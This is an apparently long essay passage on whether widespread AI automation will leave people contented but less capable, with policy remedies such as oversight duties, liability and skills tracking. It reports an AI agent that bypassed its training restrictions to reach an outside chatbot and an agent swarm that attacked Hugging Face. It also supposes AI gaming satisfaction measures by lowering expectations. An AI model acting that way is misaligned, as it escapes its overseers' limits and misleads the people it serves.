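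Some hedonists would object to enfeeblement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and an oyster's life of faint pleasure that lasts as long as you like. On the simplest hedonism, a long enough oyster life must be better. John Stuart Mill avoided this result by claiming that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are more valuable by their nature, as people who have experienced both kinds can tell. If enfeebled people could no longer follow Shakespeare, Mill would count that as a loss, though there would soon be nobody left who had experienced both kinds of pleasure and could compare them.

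### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem, without their remembering that they plugged in. In his 1989 version, they plug in for life, and friendly aliens provide the machines so that nobody has to stay outside to help others. If pleasure were all that mattered, people should plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of volunteers refused when Weijers put Nozick's earlier version to them in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014).

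The usual reply is that people refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, a preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking people to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, which they could now leave. If people valued reality for its own sake, nearly all should have wanted to leave, but many chose to stay. De Brigard concludes that refusing to plug in isn't evidence that people value contact with reality.

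Weijers thinks such reversed scenarios are biased too. He also found that about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. About 78% of the remaining volunteers still refused, so this mistake alone doesn't explain the result.

Enfeebled people would have real friends and meals, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, but they would lack accomplishment. One of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Status quo bias complicates the case for enfeeblement as much as the case against it. People who recoil from the idea today may simply be attached to the world they know, but so might an incapable population that said it was happy as it was. Its contentment would therefore be weak evidence that the change had done it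 good.

### Danaher's games

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten its end. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life, which he argues blocks achievement, makes the world harder to understand, captures people's attention, undermines their autonomy and turns them into passive recipients of wellbeing. These harms are close to enfeeblement, so Danaher accepts most of the danger and disagrees mainly about the remedy.

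Danaher considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but rejects this partly because it would leave them too dependent on technology and still working, according to the Dublin Review of Books. He prefers a life of games and virtual worlds. A game sets a goal and forbids the easiest ways of reaching it. Golf, for example, forbids carrying the ball to the hole. In an essay for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, Danaher relies on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that achieving something difficult in a game can be good even if the result is useless. On this view, it doesn't matter that a machine would do it better, as chess players have already found.

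This is a good answer for people who value achievement for its difficulty, but less so for those who value it because it helps others, since getting a golf ball into a hole doesn't meet anyone's needs. Danaher himself says that this kind of flourishing differs from the traditional kinds. Games also don't make the world easier to understand, and people could excel at them even if nobody knew how to keep the servers running.

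Danaher's claim that work is bad for most people is open to doubt. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. In one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. But many Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours, which suggests that wanting to work less is more common than wanting to stop. Danaher could reply that the winners lived among people who worked and expected them to work too.

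AI may also take jobs that people find satisfying. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares survey data on how satisfying and meaningful people find their jobs with estimates of which jobs machines could do. In the 2013 data, the easiest jobs to automate tended to be the least satisfying. By 2023 that pattern had disappeared, because language models also threaten satisfying jobs such as teaching and therapy.

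### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which AI does everything better than people can, even the things people do for their own benefit. Tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and AI edits new knowledge directly into their brains. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. A culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could solve it. The deeper problem, in Bostrom's view, is what people would live for if none of their efforts were useful.

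Bostrom thinks that enhanced minds could have far richer experiences than ours, and that AI could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. According to The Independent, some acts would still be worth doing because of who does them, such as caring for someone you love or making a gift by hand. Bostrom admits that one leading theory of meaning, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, requires a meaningful life to produce something of value, which redundant people couldn't do. But he asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough.

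According to Hammerton's reply, Bostrom suggests that rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika reach the opposite conclusion, but they don't explain how to weigh them either.

The people in Bostrom's scenario are redundant but not necessarily feeble. If AI could edit brains to give anyone any skill overnight, society could recover lost know-how at any time. But this technology doesn't exist, and people could become incapable long before it does.

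### What if people stop caring?

Rousse thinks that the debate about lost knowledge misses the more serious loss, which is of people's capacity to care. By caring he means being involved with people and projects that matter to you. It isn't necessarily admirable, since members of a drug cartel care about their business. He describes four skills that it requires:

- Receptivity is being open to something that strikes you as important before you have worked out what use it is, as when people fall in love.
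- Articulation is putting a vague concern into words that others can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women organise against mistreatment that had had no name.
- Commitment under uncertainty is staking yourself on a person or project without a guarantee that it will work out.
- Coordination is making requests and promises, keeping them, and repairing things when someone lets you down.

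Rousse argues that people keep these skills only by practising them, and that AI can take away chances to practise. If an assistant writes a difficult letter to your brother, you don't have to work out what you want to tell him, and if it always picks the "best" option for you, you don't have to take a risk.

None of this depends much on having a job. A parent, a volunteer or the secretary of a chess club uses all four skills, while an employee who lets AI write her messages and arrange her meetings may use few of them. A job does make people coordinate with others they didn't choose, which a life among friends may not. But Rousse's argument is mainly about how companies design AI, and he proposes judging a system by whether it helps users exercise these skills or does the tasks for them.

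Rousse's argument also doesn't depend on an objective list theory of wellbeing. People to whom little matters will probably be bored, which concerns a hedonist, and they will have few strong desires to satisfy, which concerns a desire theorist. But Rousse gives a philosophical account of what could happen, with no data on whether people who use AI care less about anything. The Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted are only a slight hint that he may be right.

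### Evidence from people who don't work

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a textile factory until it closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers became less active even though they had more free time. They borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. But they were also very poor, and their unemployment benefits were small and ran out, so the study can't show how they would have lived on a good income.

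Later research better separates the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health by more than the lost income explains. Jahoda argued that a job also provides a timetable, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing best, but status, a timetable and shared purpose also mattered. A generous income would therefore remove much of the harm, though probably not all. Even in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die that year and still 11% more likely 20 years later.

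Unemployed people suffer partly because others expect them to have a job. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people in the same region, are out of work too. Much of this harm might disappear if nobody worked, but it would last longer if AI displaced only some people.

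Retirees fare much better. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70% felt much the same afterwards, 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5% felt better. The study included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of the unhappiest. Even an hour or two of volunteering a week seems to help older people, so a good life may require far less structured activity than a full-time job provides.

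But most retirees chose to stop. The 20% to 30% who feel they were forced out do much worse, and AI could force out nearly everyone. Retirees have also had decades to learn skills and make friends, and many feel they have earned their rest. Nobody in these studies grew up in a society where no one had ever needed to work.

Evidence also suggests that early retirement lowers people's cognitive abilities. Retirees may therefore be the nearest real example of a contented population that is becoming less capable. A hedonist can regard them as a success, while an objective list theorist sees a loss that life satisfaction surveys don't measure. More surveys could show whether people would be content without work, but they couldn't settle whether contentment is enough for a good life.

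### Value and safety

Someone who sees no value in skill for its own sake still has a reason to want capable people around. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk with a rough formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

Enfeeblement reduces people's ability to cope when the systems that provide for them fail. Suppose the systems that feed everyone have a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that would be disastrous unless somebody corrected it. If nobody can correct it, the chance of getting through a century without disaster is about 37%. If people notice and correct nine faults out of ten, the chance is about 90%. A hedonist should care about this difference as much as anyone, because a disaster would also end people's pleasures.

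Some faults would be hard to notice because everyone was content. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that AI may pursue something easy to measure in place of what people value, as when a website maximises the time people spend watching. If an AI system had to keep people satisfied, lowering their expectations might be easier than improving their lives. People would then report high satisfaction in surveys, and only those who knew what else life could offer would have reason to complain.

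The objections from value and safety call for different remedies. If skill is good in itself, everyone should have some, but playing the cello will do as well as engineering. Safety may require only a small part of the population to be skilled, but those people need to understand the systems everyone relies on and have the authority to change them. Everyone could be a chess master and still starve if the farm software failed. With 50,000 excellent engineers, a world of billions of idle people might be quite safe, though an objective list theorist would still object to it.

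Better AI could weaken the safety objection without affecting the value objection. If independent AI systems reliably caught one another's faults, fewer human experts would be needed. Someone would still have to establish that the checkers were reliable, that they didn't all miss the same faults, and that they were checking for what people care about.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want AI that gives weight to several goods, including autonomy and knowledge, and so leaves people some things to do for themselves. That could help with both objections. But if a hedonist asked such a system for dinner and got a cookery lesson, she might reasonably complain that it was imposing someone else's idea of a good life on her. Making her learn something would be easier to justify if other people's safety depended on it, which is why some countries require first-aid training for a driving licence.

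## Would societies notice the process and stop it?

In the argument for enfeeblement, people hand over work and decisions for decades with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. He says they treat people as onlookers and include no serious resistance, conflict or reversal.

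Jedlička gives several reasons to expect resistance. People react to what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right. Economists disagree about whether AI or remote work reduced junior hiring, for example, but the political response depends more on which one the public blames. The professionals AI now threatens may also be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. And people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička imagines a conflict between a bloc of "AI-loyalists", who depend on the AI industry for their living, and people who have lost jobs or autonomy. This conflict could redirect AI before it becomes very advanced, because people also react to what they expect AI to do.

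Some historical evidence supports Jedlička. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but he cites the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI.

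The writers won because the studios needed them. If AI could have written the scripts, a strike would have cost the studios little. So Jedlička's objection is strong for the early stages of the process and weaker for the later ones. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let x be the share of decisions that organisations have ceded. Suppose competition pushes x up at a rate a, and resistance takes back a fraction b of the ceded decisions each year:

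x(next) = x + a × x × (1 − x) − b × x

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the process stops when organisations have ceded two thirds of decisions. But if resistance weakens as people lose influence, so that b shrinks in proportion to 1 − x, then x keeps rising towards 100%. Resistance only slows the rise, which takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 15 years without resistance.

Jedlička doesn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth. He accepts that events could unfold gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that suppressing a revolt may strengthen a government.

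### Slow adoption, and control as a job

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Organisations in areas such as medicine also have to satisfy regulators before they let AI make decisions that could endanger people's lives.

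They also expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work. Just as factory workers now set up and watch machines that do what their predecessors did by hand, people would specify what AI should do, monitor it and limit its access to other systems. This control doesn't require a person to check every output. An insurer could cap what its software may pay out in a day and investigate whenever payments reached the cap.

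Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Late in 2025 they published a joint statement with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances explosively. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be one if it were deployed soon. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They therefore disagree mostly about how soon strong AGI will exist and how fast organisations will adopt it.

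The evidence on how fast organisations adopt AI is mixed. Danish workplaces changed little in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the software company that set out to double its output did so in ten months, and human review shrank as it did. Anthropic already leaves most monitoring of its agents to other programs, so AI can take over control as well. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

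### Who would notice, and who would object

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and describes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail because of lagging indicators, which show a problem only after it has developed. Many indicators of enfeeblement probably lag. For example, an insurer that stops training claims handlers cuts its costs at once, but may not notice the lack of new handlers until the last experienced ones retire twenty years later.

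Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would intervene successfully even if they noticed the process, because those who gain from automation also gain the means to shape policy and opinion. Suppose a union has 10,000 members who each pay €200 a year. If automation eliminates half their jobs, the union's income falls from €2 million to €1 million, while the companies that automated have more to spend on lobbying.

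European AI law fits this account fairly well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies asked the European Union to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years, and in 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by a year or more. But the technical standards that firms needed weren't ready, so lobbying may not have been decisive. Companies also sometimes lose. Several large technology companies had wanted a ban on state AI laws in the US, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

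Governments might also be too busy with visible crises to notice or stop the process. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that such crises draw money and staff away from slow, invisible problems. For example, an economist hired to forecast those problems keeps having to help with the latest emergency and eventually leaves. The government then relies more on AI because it has fewer staff who can do the work without it. The values that people built into its AI systems also go out of date, and too few officials remain to revise them.

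In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. With better procedures for challenging AI and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems, it takes 25 to 35 years. These figures are weak evidence about real governments, because in the model lost capacity is very hard to rebuild. The insurer and the makers of Fogbank could rebuild theirs as long as somebody could still teach or experiment. But the mechanism is plausible. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, also expects people to make much AI policy amid overlapping emergencies.

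Political institutions are slow as well. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether people would slow AI down despite competitive pressure. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories in one version, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. Since each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask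 for a slowdown to begin immediately.

That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down because of the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

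Later that month, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent had bypassed its restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's view that the September pause put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

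On 30 November both companies went further. Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

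In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law, including a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for every leading company and powers for authorities to block unsafe training or deployment. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. Diario TI points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

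### How far did companies resist competition?

These steps are evidence that competition leaves companies some choice. Amodei thinks competition can even help. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. An insurer might similarly attract better claims handlers by letting them make real decisions.

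But the concessions were small. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then total 84 days, or 12 to 18 months if each lasted 60 to 90 days.

They are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds had to buy the shares that day. Embedded evaluators were supposed to help, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they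 promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI argues that without shared standards, a company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. As with the two rival insurers, better information could solve the problem if the companies lack only trust in each other, but otherwise they would need enforcement.

China makes enforcement harder. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead isn't that long, so he expects that an international agreement will be needed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about acting alone. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models. A slower American industry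 would give Chinese companies less to copy, so America could slow down somewhat and probably still keep its lead. Both could be right, because America's lead might survive a delay of months but not one of years.

The pauses are weak evidence that societies would stop enfeeblement. Accidents and fear of losing control over AI research prompted them. An attack has a date, a victim and a company to blame, but a claims handler who stops reading the files doesn't prompt an emergency meeting. The pauses also let people keep using existing AI, and an insurer can cede its claims decisions to those systems.

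The companies were also unusually well placed to act, because a few firms lead the industry and their chief executives know one another. Thousands of insurers, hospitals and law firms would find it much harder to agree on how many decisions to leave to people.

OpenAI's proposal comes close to the concern about enfeeblement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI say they want people to keep their agency as well as their safety. According to Diario TI's summary, they argue that even AI that shared human values perfectly could escape control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. But limiting future models would not reduce reliance on today's, so slowing frontier development needs to be combined with measures that address other steps in the enfeeblement argument.

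| Measure | What it would interrupt |
|---|---|
| Human oversight duties | Ceding decisions |
| Ban on dismissal by AI alone | Ceding decisions about staff |
| Liability for unreviewed errors | Dropping review to save money |
| Regular practice without AI | Deskilling |
| Protected training posts | The loss of new experts |
| Public or broad ownership of compute | Loss of income and leverage |
| Tracking of human abilities | Failure to notice |

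### Keeping a person in the decision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

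These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The list includes setting prices for life and health insurance but not settling ordinary claims, so the duties would probably not apply to the insurer's claims department at all.

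If the duty did apply, the cost would depend on how seriously the insurer took it. If handlers spent five minutes on each of 1,200 claims a day, the work would take 100 hours a day, or between 12 and 13 full-time people, and cost about €600,000 a year, or €2 a claim. At 30 seconds a claim, it would cost 20 cents. With either review, the insurer could show an inspector a trained person with a working stop button. The most likely failure is therefore that firms choose the 30-second review, which the evidence on automation bias suggests would catch few errors. Regulators could make it harder to get by with such a review by planting errors and publishing how many the reviewers caught, but Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

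California's 2026 law against dismissal by AI alone takes less work to comply with, because firms dismiss people far less often than they settle claims. If a company with 1,000 staff dismisses 50 a year and a manager spends two hours on each case, the work takes 100 hours a year. Two hours is enough to speak to the employee and find out something that wasn't in the software's data. The child-abuse hotline staff in Pennsylvania were useful because they had this kind of information.

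The law's effect then depends on what counts as "alone". European data protection law has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 2018, and Uber drivers still had to sue over dismissals in which staff had played only a token part. The California law also does nothing for someone whose job disappears because AI can do it. The insurer's ten clerks would have no claim if a manager had decided to replace them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2025 as too broad, so a stronger one may have little chance of becoming law.

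### Making firms pay for errors

Liability lets firms choose how much review they need. A firm that had to compensate everyone harmed by an unreviewed error would review decisions whenever review cost less than the expected damage, and no inspector would have to judge whether its reviewers were attentive.

Courts can already apply ordinary law to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules cover software, so people injured by defective AI can sue its maker without proving negligence. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have helped victims prove that firms using AI were at fault.

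If liability fails, the most likely reason is that most victims never sue or can't prove what went wrong. Air Canada had to pay about C$800, and few people would go to court for that amount. For the engineering firm that reviewed building designs, review became worthwhile only once the firm had to pay a little under a fifth of other people's losses. If courts award only the actual loss, victims would therefore have to win compensation in about a fifth of cases to make review worthwhile. If they won in only a tenth, courts would have to award nearly twice the loss each time.

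A legal presumption could help by making the firm prove, after an error causes harm, that someone properly reviewed the decision, instead of making the victim prove that nobody did. This would require honest firms to keep more records and could make them keep people on decisions that AI makes better. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care even when they comply with AI regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but can't ensure safety by itself. Neither regulation nor liability gives the insurer much reason to preserve a skill it may need in twenty years, because nobody can sue it for losing that skill.

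### Keeping skills in use

Regular practice without AI deals with deskilling directly, but the more AI helps, the more output is lost during practice. If claims handlers are five times as productive with AI and work one day in twenty without it, they lose four fifths of a day's usual output every twenty days, or 4%. That is a lot for a firm with thin profits, so firms are likely to keep up the practice only where a regulator requires it of every competitor.

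The studies of airline pilots support holding practice days, but aviation also shows how the measure can fail. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the aviation regulator had no adequate way to check whether pilots got enough training in flying by hand. Managers also have reason to hold practice days when work is light and the cases are easy, which would leave claims handlers without practice on hard cases. A regulator would learn more by picking the day and the cases at random, though this would cause some delays for customers.

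Practice preserves skills only in people who already have them. To ensure that new people acquire them, a government could protect training posts, either by paying firms to employ juniors whose routine work AI could do more cheaply or by requiring firms to employ a certain number. In the earlier example, an insurer lost €35,000 a year on each trainee. Suppose a country decides it needs 1,000 people who can judge complicated claims, and each works for 25 years after four years of training. It would have to produce 40 a year and have 160 in training at any time, which would cost €5.6 million a year. Even if half the trainees dropped out at the end of their training, the cost would be only €11.2 million a year.

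Doing this for a few essential occupations is therefore cheap, but doing it for every occupation would cost far more. Sahoo would protect this spending constitutionally, so that the money couldn't be diverted to the next crisis, and would accept the waste. He also wants people to deliberate on some important decisions even where AI would decide better, because people who never deliberate lose the ability to do it.

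Subsidised training can go to the wrong people. In 2017 Britain introduced a levy on large employers, who could recover the money by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices in England fell by about a quarter the next year, and employers spent much of the money on management courses and other training for existing staff. A firm with protected posts could also let its trainees use AI for everything and end up with certified handlers who had never judged a difficult claim. Testing trainees without AI would guard against that, as it does for chess players and programmers.

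### Sharing the ownership of compute

Public or broad ownership of compute would give people income from the machines that replaced them and might give them some say over what the machines do. It would not preserve their skills, and it could weaken the incentive to learn by making a job less necessary.

A fund that paid every adult an income would also need a lot of capital. At an annual return of 5%, paying someone €10,000 a year takes €200,000. For a country with 50 million adults, that is €10 trillion. A government could build up the fund gradually by taking shares in AI companies instead of part of their taxes, and the fund would grow with the industry. But the government would have to start while most people still earned wages and saw little need for the fund.

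The best-known working example is Alaska, which since 1982 has paid every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment is popular, but in 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut it from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans had no enforceable right to the full amount, even though they could vote and strike. A dividend from compute could be cut in the same way, and by then people might have less leverage to defend it.

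Dividends could also change what voters want. In Jedlička's terms, broad ownership would turn most of the population into AI-loyalists, because anything that slowed automation would reduce their income. That would make conflict less likely but remove one of the forces that might stop the process. A fund that paid a fixed share of national income, whoever earned it, would give people less reason to oppose limits on AI.

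### Measuring what people can still do

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger propose tracking human abilities over time. This would help societies notice a decline, though it wouldn't prevent any of the steps the argument describes. People would have to be tested without AI, because its help could hide a loss of skill, as it did in the Turkish students' practice grades.

Governments could build on existing surveys at modest cost. The OECD tests the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving of adults in about 30 countries. Its latest round, in 2022 and 2023, took place as chatbots were arriving, which makes it a useful baseline. But the rounds were about ten years apart, which is too long if skills can fade within a few years.

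A general survey would also miss the know-how Russell worries about. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 1,000 can restart the power grid after a complete failure. A random sample of 5,000 people would probably include none of them, so the survey could show excellent numeracy even if the country had lost all its grid engineers. For essential occupations, governments would need to count the people who can do the work and test them, as the insurer would by switching off its software for a day.

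Diario TI reports that OpenAI's proposed limit would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. The limit should therefore fall if people became less capable, but OpenAI proposes to measure the models, mainly by how well they predict the next word of a text. Without a comparable measure of people, nobody could tell whether the gap between AI and people was growing because AI had improved or because people had become less capable.

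The most likely failure is that figures showing a decline are published and nobody acts on them. Between the last two rounds of the OECD survey, adult literacy fell or stagnated in most countries, and this prompted no emergency measures. Chatbots can hardly have caused that decline, so if literacy falls again in the next round, companies that sell AI can point out that the decline began before their products existed. Governments could reduce this problem by testing people who rely on AI separately from similar people who don't, and by deciding in advance how large a difference would require them to act.
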